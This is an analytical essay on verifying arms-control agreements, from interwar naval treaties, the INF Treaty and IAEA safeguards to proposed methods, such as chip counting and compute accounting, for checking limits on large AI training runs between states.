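Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Buyers in Milgrom's model similarly infer that a salesman who leaves something out is hiding bad news. This inference is unreliable when disclosure would itself harm the party disclosing, and for Saddam disclosure could have been fatal.

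Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. This goes further than their evidence, because the trade-off explains Iraq's behaviour much better than it explains the American decision to go to war. The American government wanted Saddam gone while the inspections were under way, and might have found another reason to invade. Iraq's plan to resume its programmes also means inspectors would have had to stay indefinitely.

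### Warships and aircraft between the world wars

The great powers limited their largest warships in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, without inspections. Each battleship took several years to build in an open shipyard, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear about a new one. The treaties held back naval competition until the mid-1930s.

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, so neither spies nor newspapers could show whether a country was complying. France insisted on inspections because it feared Germany. Britain refused them, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level". The Admiralty thought this was acceptable only if other countries did not know. Britain had promised to defend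 France against a German attack, and a cabinet committee heard in 1933 that inspections would show the French how little the promise was worth. The Americans worried that inspections would show Japan too much of their defences in the Philippines.

This is probably the best evidence for the theory, because the same countries reached different results for different weapons in the same years, and general hostility between them can't explain the difference. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman considered whether governments were trying to restrict offensive weapons and spare defensive ones. They found little sign of this in the records, partly because each government argued that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

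The argument that inspections could have verified limits on land and air forces is open to doubt. Its example is Germany in the 1920s, where Allied inspectors enforced the Treaty of Versailles, and both Britain and France thought they succeeded. But *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. The paper cites the historian Richard Shuster, who found that inspectors struggled to tell military machinery from commercial machinery. One firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery under cover of railway work.

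### Two rounds of missile talks

Between 1980 and 1983, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on limits for land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could not count the missiles reliably because they were small and their launchers could move at night. The Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet government refused because it believed inspectors would study weapons the treaty did not cover.

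As an agreement became more likely, the Americans realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal. It would have let Soviet inspectors into plants that worked on stealth technology and advanced radar. Officials nicknamed the proposal "Fruit Loops", because inspectors could have demanded to see even a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections.

One Soviet factory was especially difficult to inspect because it made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The first stages of the two missiles were identical, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage inside its closed canister. The scanner showed whether a banned missile was leaving but revealed very little about the permitted ones.

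In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that the inspected state must be able to see for itself what a device collects, or it will assume that the device collects more. The Soviet side watched closely enough to complain, even after the treaty took effect, that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. It allowed short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring at the gate of one factory in each country. The inspections would end after a set period, which limited how much either side could learn.

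The Soviet leadership came to accept inspection partly because Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, and his advisers concluded that the generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. At an August 1986 Politburo meeting on conventional forces, the chief of the general staff objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", but the politicians overruled him.

Coe and Vaynman treat both developments as evidence that the trade-off had become milder. The scanner fits their theory well, because it let the Americans check what they needed while seeing less of everything else. But the Soviet change could equally have happened because a new leader overruled his army. Most of the evidence about how dangerous inspections seemed comes from officials who were arguing for or against them, so their fear of espionage is hard to separate from their other motives.

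### Secrecy inside the state

Foreign inspectors need the consent of officials whose job is to protect secrets. The United States classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much damage its release could do. People may see it only if they have a security clearance and need the information for their work. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the patent office order an applicant not to disclose an invention if disclosure might harm national security, and the office can renew the order every year. The order can apply even if the government did not pay for the research, so a company may be unable to show inspectors its own discovery.

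Officials within the same government often disagree about inspection. In 1984, when the United States was drafting a treaty against chemical weapons, the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted inspectors to have unimpeded access to all military and government-owned facilities. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected that the Soviet Union could get into unrelated secret sites just by filing a complaint. They also did not want the United States to propose anything it could not accept itself, as it had sometimes done when it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and look worse for it.

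### What the theory leaves out

Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that domestic politics often hinders arms control, but they think it does so mainly because of the trade-off. If inspections were safe, a government could accept as many as the other side's most suspicious politicians demanded.

Fear of espionage only partly explains the dispute in the test-ban talks over whether to allow three inspections or seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that seismologists had calculated neither number. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. Kennedy mentioned Congress's concerns in his letter, while Khrushchev answered that he thought inspections unnecessary and was agreeing to a few only for the sake of a treaty. It is also hard to see what an escorted inspector could have learned on a seventh visit to a small area that would have been much more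 dangerous than what the first three had revealed.

Opponents of an agreement can also exploit real technical doubts. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but it was unclear how practical this would be. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's work, describes how opponents of a test ban assumed that muffling would be easy and treated any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the treaty.

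Public opinion mattered too. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists the wish to beat the other side in "the court of public opinion" among the problems in the 1958–1961 talks. In 1962 Kennedy considered supporting a British compromise partly because he was fairly sure the Soviet Union would reject it and take the blame.

A state that is ahead may not want a deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides divide a fixed total, so some division is always better for both than an arms race. That may not hold for a technology that would give its owner a decisive and permanent advantage. Daley argues that if a lead in frontier AI had this effect, the leading country would have no reason to warn others of its progress, even if they would welcome the warning.

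A state can also refuse inspection because it is behind. A Soviet negotiator said in 1961 that his country had resumed nuclear tests because the United States was ahead. An American proposal in 1964 to freeze the number of long-range missiles would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind.

The model also treats arming as pure waste, but many military technologies also have civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could have made mechanised armies much easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, because nobody would have needed to work out which factories were making trucks for the army. But the ban might have harmed the civilian economy too much to be worthwhile, and their model does not include that harm.

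### Two properties of a technology

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so Vaynman and Volpe ask which kinds of overlap make agreement difficult. They describe each technology by two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. When the difference is hard to see, a state has to monitor its rivals more closely to detect cheating.

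Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. It tends to be high for cheap technologies with many uses. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, while an inspector at a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and products. In Coe and Vaynman's model, low distinguishability means that a deal needs more monitoring, and high integration means that a state can safely accept less.

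Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They split some of these into separate periods because the technology had changed, for a total of 29 episodes.

| Telling military from civilian use | How widely it is used | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Few uses | 2 | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970; early satellites |
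| Hard | Few uses, at least in the military | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology; chemical weapons |
| Easy | Many uses, military or civilian | 16 | 16 | Warships; tanks; aircraft |
| Hard | Many uses, military or civilian | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons; drones since 2006; biotechnology since 1953 |

Arms control agreements differ in how much inspection they allow, depending on the technology. Where military use was easy to recognise but the technology was widespread, states relied on their own intelligence or restricted where and when inspectors could go. Nuclear technology needed close inspection because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. States could tolerate this because nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

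Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. This probably overstates the support slightly. They count the absence of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support, though there is little sign that governments wanted one. Victors imposed three of the 16 agreements in the third row on defeated countries, but Vaynman and Volpe do count these as neutral. They give chemicals and modern biotechnology the same ratings on both properties, yet put them in different rows. They attribute the difference to biotechnology companies having more valuable secrets and resisting inspection harder. This is plausible, but it means that the two ratings alone could not have predicted the result.

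Technologies that changed over time provide more persuasive evidence. When the missile freeze failed in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe emphasise the changes in the rockets. Both probably mattered, because even sharp photographs were of limited use if analysts couldn't tell whether they showed a missile or a space rocket.

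Space weapons became harder to tell apart from peaceful spacecraft as the technology developed. American intelligence agencies could tell the early Soviet satellites apart quite well, and the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit had no provisions for verification. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first round, the Soviets repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove it was not one.

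### Missiles, biotechnology and AI data centres

A missile in a silo is among the easiest powerful weapons to monitor because it is large, stays in place and has few other uses. Biotechnology is among the hardest technologies to monitor. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, often in a building full of unrelated trade secrets. The 1972 convention against biological weapons has no standing inspection system, and the Soviet Union violated it for years. Political disputes, including those over export controls and biological defence research, also contributed to the lack of an inspection system.

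Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be as difficult as the technologies in the bottom row of their table. To find out whether an AI system was military, an inspector might have to examine its inner workings, which could reveal a lot about other systems built the same way. In their appendix, they also rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used.

Daley puts the data centres that train frontier models somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. They are fairly easy to find because they are big buildings that use a great deal of electricity and need thousands of advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain. It is much harder to know what is going on inside, since the same chips may serve a commercial chatbot, an intelligence agency and a weapons programme. An inspector who studied the chips, their connections and the network traffic might learn how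 quickly a country could mobilise its compute and where the bottlenecks were.

The difficulty of inspection depends heavily on the rule. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to find out what each system was for. Daley considers a different agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of compute. This would cover both civilian and military runs, so inspectors would need to know only a run's size. This is like limiting all motor vehicles instead of only tanks, except that a declaration would burden the civilian economy far less than a ban. But inspectors would still be looking for undeclared runs in buildings full of other secrets, and better training methods could allow a run below the threshold to produce a model the two countries had meant to cover.

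Daley also expects these problems to make one another worse. A country that fears espionage will hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand closer monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage. AI could add to the problem. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments, especially if a rival's AI system combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. A cautious government would also have to consider what a future AI system could work out from records its rival had stored years earlier.

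Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do with AI instead of what they build. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 similarly banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states keep making them. Violations of such a rule are easier to see, and states don't have to open their laboratories to prove compliance. However, other states can respond only after the harm has happened, which is a serious weakness if a single use could be catastrophic.

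For agreements that do require access, engineers are trying to design chips that could prove how their owners had used them without revealing the details, much as the scanner did for missiles. A neutral inspectorate could also examine everything and report only whether a state was complying, but the state would have to believe that none of the inspectors were spying for its rival, as some inspectors in Iraq were.

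## What international inspection has achieved since 1945

In July 1944, a year before the first nuclear test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned President Roosevelt that the atomic bomb would start an arms race unless the great powers stopped keeping such work secret from one another. Governments rejected his idea but later built several narrower inspection systems. These have had real successes, but they have lost much of their access since 2020.

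### Bohr's open world

Bohr (1950), in *Open Letter to the United Nations*, quotes at length from the 1944 memorandum and two later ones. Bohr argued that the first country to build the bomb would soon lose its lead, because scientists kept finding easier ways to make the material. Other countries would then race in secret to catch up, and the danger to everyone would outlast any advantage to the leader. A promise alone not to build bombs would not help, since nobody could tell who was keeping it. In March 1945 Bohr therefore called for universal access to scientific discoveries and for international control of "every major technical enterprise, industrial as well as military". In return, each country would get a guarantee of common security and a share in the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

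Bohr was right that the lead would be short. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence analysts. But bombs did not become as easy to make as Bohr expected, and only nine states have them today.

Secrecy may not have been the main cause of the arms race. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The United States kept building missiles after it learned in 1961 that it was far ahead. Openness can correct a government's mistake about a rival's strength, but the government may still want the weapons.

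Bohr thought inspectors could detect the production of bomb material because it takes unusual plants and a lot of effort. This has held up fairly well for reactors. It is less true of centrifuges, which a state can hide underground, and much less true of military preparations in general, which Bohr also wanted states to be open about.

Bohr's boldest premise was that openness would create trust as well as require it. He reasoned that governments could judge one another's sincerity only once they began discussing what each would concede. By 1948 he argued that even a refusal would be useful, because a government that refused would be admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause. But a government may also refuse because it is weak, as Britain did in 1933. When President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the two superpowers let each other photograph their military sites from the air,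 the Soviet Union declined and suffered little as a result.

Argentina and Brazil are better evidence for Bohr's view that openness builds trust. From 1987 their presidents invited each other to enrichment plants that both countries had built in secret, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material. However, both countries had recently replaced military governments and neither had a bomb, so some of the trust existed before the visits began.

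Bohr took the idea to Winston Churchill on May 16, 1944. *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud) describes the meeting as a disaster. Churchill was busy preparing for D-Day and hardly let Bohr explain. Roosevelt was much friendlier in August, but in September the two leaders rejected the proposal and ordered enquiries into Bohr, who had received a letter from a physicist in Moscow. Churchill wrote that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

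They had partly misunderstood the proposal. Meade (2023), in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, reproduces a 1964 talk in which Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, explained that Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk privately to Stalin before the bomb existed, rather than announce the bomb to the world. Oppenheimer saw nothing in Stalin's behaviour to suggest this would have worked, but thought the attempt might have cured Americans of their "delusions about the effectiveness of secrecy".

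### The Baruch Plan

The first detailed American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, assumed that inspectors could not adequately police national bomb-related industries. It proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. This would make violations much easier to recognise, because a state caught running such a plant could not claim a peaceful purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would have a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

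Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of the speech, calls for swift punishment of violators, with no veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but a survey of the world's uranium would be among the first steps. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Under the plan, it would have had to reveal both its progress and its supplies before the Americans gave up anything.

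The Soviet counterproposal had the opposite flaw. It required states to destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect and left each state to punish its own violators. In November Stalin approved adding permanent inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, cautions that Stalin's close attention to the talks doesn't mean he wanted an agreement. In August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb.

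The commission approved the American plan on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had no realistic chance of adoption.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that better drafting would not have saved the plan. Stalin was determined to have a bomb, many American officials wanted to keep theirs, and any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have seemed a mortal threat to the Soviets. This seems right, though the evidence on the Soviet side is thinner. According to Oppenheimer, American officers had noticed the same difficulty at home and said the plan could work only if there were no secret military installations anywhere.

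### How nuclear safeguards work

The first safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Safeguards spread widely after the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under that treaty, five states may keep nuclear weapons, and every other member promises not to acquire them and accepts inspection of all its nuclear material.

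Each of these states declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and reports every change. Inspectors weigh items, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. From time to time the plant operator measures everything on site, and the inspectors check the result against the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with 109.5 kg, half a kilogram is missing. That could be a theft or a measurement error. The IAEA judges how serious a missing amount is by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb, including losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so critics consider the threshold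 too high.

The agency also aims to detect a diversion before the state could finish a weapon. It tries to do so within one month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

Accounting alone can't meet these goals at a very large plant. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 260 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities, has to be missing before they have a 95% chance of noticing. Inspectors at such plants therefore check the inventory more often and rely heavily on cameras, seals and their own constant presence.

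Accounting also cannot find material that a state never declared, as Iraq's secret programme showed in 1991. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that is now in force in over 140 states. Under it, a state also declares its uranium mines, centrifuge factories and related research, and inspectors can visit other places at as little as 24 hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces with cotton swabs to pick up particles too small to see. In 2003 inspectors found traces of enriched uranium on swabs from a workshop in Tehran, although Iran had renovated the building. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there.

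Inspectors had already caught North Korea by similar means. In 1992 it claimed to have separated plutonium only once, but samples showed that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had detected the false claim, but it can't punish violations. It can only report them to the UN Security Council and member states, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains.

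### Technology in exchange for inspection

Partly because they were promised access to civilian nuclear technology, most states accepted permanent inspection while five others kept their nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 on a treaty that would only stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Other states objected, and the final text included the promise.

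*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models when such a bargain holds, with AI as its main example. In the model, a leader and a laggard are racing towards a powerful breakthrough. Under a deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either side breaks the deal, they go back to racing.

In one example, the winner of the race gains 1 unit in every later period and the loser loses 4. A side that is one discovery behind will race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is two behind, both sides prefer the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing, because it no longer fears losing. When the loser loses only 1 unit per period, there is no gap at which both sides prefer the deal. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier to reach, because the leader still fears losing when it is further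 ahead.

Sharing technology with the laggard can work where paying it to stop research would not, because a laggard that stops falls further behind until the leader has no reason to keep paying. Some deals in the model also hold when the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, provided that the research is expensive or likely to cause an accident.

The NPT fits the idea of a bargain reasonably well. Several states were close to a bomb in the 1960s, which gave the superpowers a reason to offer something, and most others were far enough behind to accept. But Stafford and Trager acknowledge that some historians doubt the United States saw the treaty as such a bargain. They also cite evidence that states which receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, though joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance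 Research* (2025) reports a different explanation, that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

### Chemical weapons and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, goes further than the NPT because no member may keep chemical weapons. Members declare their stockpiles, their former weapons factories, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the weapons being destroyed and make routine visits to the civilian plants, usually with two to five days' notice.

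Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The accused state can't refuse, but it may use managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. It may cover equipment, lock away papers, switch off computers, or let inspectors pick a few rooms at random. If it keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to prove in some other way that nothing illegal is there. Inspectors can also set their chemical analyser to report only substances relevant to the convention, so that it does not reveal a company's recipe.

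This was a sensible answer to American agencies' worry in 1984 that a rival could get into any secret site just by filing a complaint. But the convention lets a state wait up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site, which is enough time to move a small laboratory. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a demand to inspect its own sites in return.

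Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. Undeclared weapons have been a bigger problem. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, yet international investigators found that its government used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. In 2018, a few months after the OPCW confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, a former Russian spy in England was poisoned with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain asked the OPCW to identify the poison but did not demand an inspection in Russia.

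### Biological weapons and the failed protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. Since 1987 members have agreed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and defence research, but many don't send one, and nobody checks those that arrive.

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to randomly chosen declared sites, and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets and the country's biological defences. The other members then gave up on the draft.

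The first objection was partly right. Material accounting works for plutonium because a state can't make 8 kg out of a few grams, but bacteria multiply, so a culture too small for anyone to notice it missing can grow into a dangerous quantity within days. Visits could still have made cheating harder, since a large programme like the Soviet one needs production plants, test sites and thousands of staff. Journalists revealed that September that the United States had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomb. The United States considered this legal defensive research, but inspectors might well have asked about it.

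### The end of Open Skies and New START

Eisenhower's idea of mutual flights became the Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002. Its members, which included Russia, the United States and most of Europe, could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's whole territory at about three days' notice. The cameras could show objects about 30 cm across, and any member could buy copies of the pictures. American satellites already took more detailed pictures, so the flights mattered most to smaller countries without their own satellites. The United States left in November 2020 after accusing Russia of restricting flights near Kaliningrad and Georgia. Russia left in December 2021, and the treaty continues among the remaining members.

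New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. They exchanged data on the number and location of their missiles and bombers, and each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the hosts first covered to hide their design. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons.

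Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In August 2022 Russia barred inspectors, complaining that Western sanctions kept its own teams from reaching American sites, according to the Russian state agency TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation because of Western support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data.

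The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no binding limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals. Washington never accused Russia of exceeding the limits, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, although without inspections it was harder to know how many warheads each missile carried. The United States wants any new treaty to include China, which refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. In November Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article from Russian state media, but their agreement doesn't restore any inspections.

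New START is evidence against Bohr's hope that openness creates trust. Nine years of regular visits were not enough to keep inspections going once relations between the United States and Russia broke down over Ukraine.

### Iran's missing uranium

The IAEA can no longer track about 440 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%. This is more than ten "significant quantities", each roughly the amount needed to make one bomb. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into the damaged ones since. A deal reached in Cairo that September to resume full inspections stalled after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, according to Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution*.

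Inspectors in Iran have visited only the Bushehr power plant since a second war began in February 2026. In a November 13 report, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency aims to detect any diversion of this kind of material within a month, but it has been unable to check the stockpile for about 18 months. Its board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years.

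Iran's ambassador has asked whether information from inspections could guide new attacks, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* from the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News. Iran, China and Russia want guarantees against further strikes before inspections fully resume. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Iran can't suspend its obligations on its own and that there is no technical obstacle to a visit, as The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections* (2026) reports. Iran's fear is reasonable, because a report that located its uranium would also show an attacker where to aim. But a government planning to build a bomb would also want secrecy, and outsiders can't tell which motive Iran has.

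### What partial transparency achieved

| System | What states declare | Who looks | What stays hidden | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material and plants; with the Additional Protocol, also mines, research and centrifuge factories | IAEA inspectors | The five recognised nuclear powers' weapons; unrelated secrets | Iraq's programme before 1991; Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until 2002 |
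| Chemical convention | Stockpiles, weapons factories and certain civilian plants | OPCW inspectors | Unrelated military and trade secrets | Some of Syria's weapons |
| Biological convention | Laboratories and defence research, in unchecked yearly reports | Nobody | Almost everything | The Soviet programme |
| Open Skies | Little; the flights gather the information | Crews from other members, with hosts on board | Anything indoors or too small to photograph | Anything moved before a flight |
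| New START | Long-range missiles, bombers and launchers | American and Russian inspectors | Warhead designs; stored and short-range weapons | No known breach of the limits |

The destruction of chemical weapons is the most certain achievement, because inspectors watched it happen. The effect of nuclear safeguards is harder to measure. About 40 countries could build a bomb and only nine have one today, but alliances, cost and public opinion also discouraged many of the others. Safeguards at least made it difficult to secretly use a declared civilian plant for weapons, which pushed governments that cheated towards secret plants that took more time and money. Under New START, each side could plan around a known number of deployed weapons instead of assuming the worst case.

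South Africa came closest to full transparency for authorised inspectors. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the NPT in 1991. After President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993, the government let the IAEA go almost anywhere it asked. Inspectors checked years of operating records from the enrichment plant and found no sign that any uranium was missing. However, South Africa had shredded the bomb designs before letting them in.

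## How AI development could be checked across borders

No state has let a rival inspect its AI data centres, so any account of how this would work is partly hypothetical. Suppose the United States and China adopt a version of the agreement that Daley uses as a test case, and agree to declare in advance every training run above 10²⁶ operations. Each country's law would require laboratories, cloud providers and other operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The two governments would jointly run a technical secretariat, which would receive a narrow set of those records, compare them with lists of chips, and ask for an inspection if it found a discrepancy.

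Each country would get advance warning of what the other was building, and neither would have to stop training anything. Daley thinks both might want that warning if neither expects a small lead to last.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of such an agreement into four parts: confirming that the chips did the declared work, that this work obeyed the rule, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will choose the violation least likely to be detected, so if the chance of detection is 90% for three of the parts and 20% for the fourth, the chance for the whole agreement is about 20%.

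### Declaring the sites and counting the chips

A declared data centre with 50,000 chips, each as fast as those in the earlier example, can do about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so it could reach the threshold in 58 days.

Both governments may be reluctant to hand over their full lists of sites on the first day, because the lists would also help someone planning an attack. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed a solution for arms control in which a state commits cryptographically to a complete declaration at the start, but reveals the sensitive entries in stages, as inspections and diplomacy advance. The other side can confirm that no entry has been changed since, but it still needs inspections to find out whether the original entries were true and complete. Baker and colleagues consider the location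 of a data centre less sensitive than the work it does, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

The secretariat then has to count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret buildings, because many data centres can train a model together and the chip supply chain is narrow. Inspectors could start immediately with low-tech methods, visiting each site, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

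Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them elsewhere, enough to reach the threshold in 289 days. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random from the list, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be missing. This check would show where the chips are, but not what they are being used for.

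This works only for chips on the list. A state could also have unlisted chips that it bought before the agreement or got from smugglers. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, but concede that chips already in use would be harder to trace.

A chip could also prove roughly where it was by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds can't be more than 500 km from the server. The reply reveals little more than the chip's region. But each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

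Small clusters are a more serious gap. In a paper described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Robi Rahman simulated training across many linked clusters that were each too small to trigger monitoring. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superhuman AI.) Rahman found that training could pass 10²⁶ operations this way with less than $4 billion of hardware. A large state could afford that, but it would have to buy, power and staff the clusters without anyone reporting it.

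### Accounting for every chip-hour

Once the secretariat knows where the chips are, it has to find out what they were used for. In compute accounting, the operator keeps a log of every job and shows that too little chip time remains for a violation. Our data centre has 4.5 million chip-days in a 90-day period, and a banned run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 2.9 million. If the operator can prove that 4.3 million chip-days went to declared work, the remaining 200,000 are enough for only 7% of that run.

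But the log could be false, so the secretariat needs evidence that doesn't come from the operator. One source is the electricity supply, because chips use more power when they work harder. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on NVIDIA's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computation an inspector with power readings couldn't rule out. The last column applies the paper's percentages to our data centre.

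| What the inspector can do | Hidden computation, as a share of declared capacity | Time for a hidden run to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Read power use, in the worst case | 116% | 50 days |
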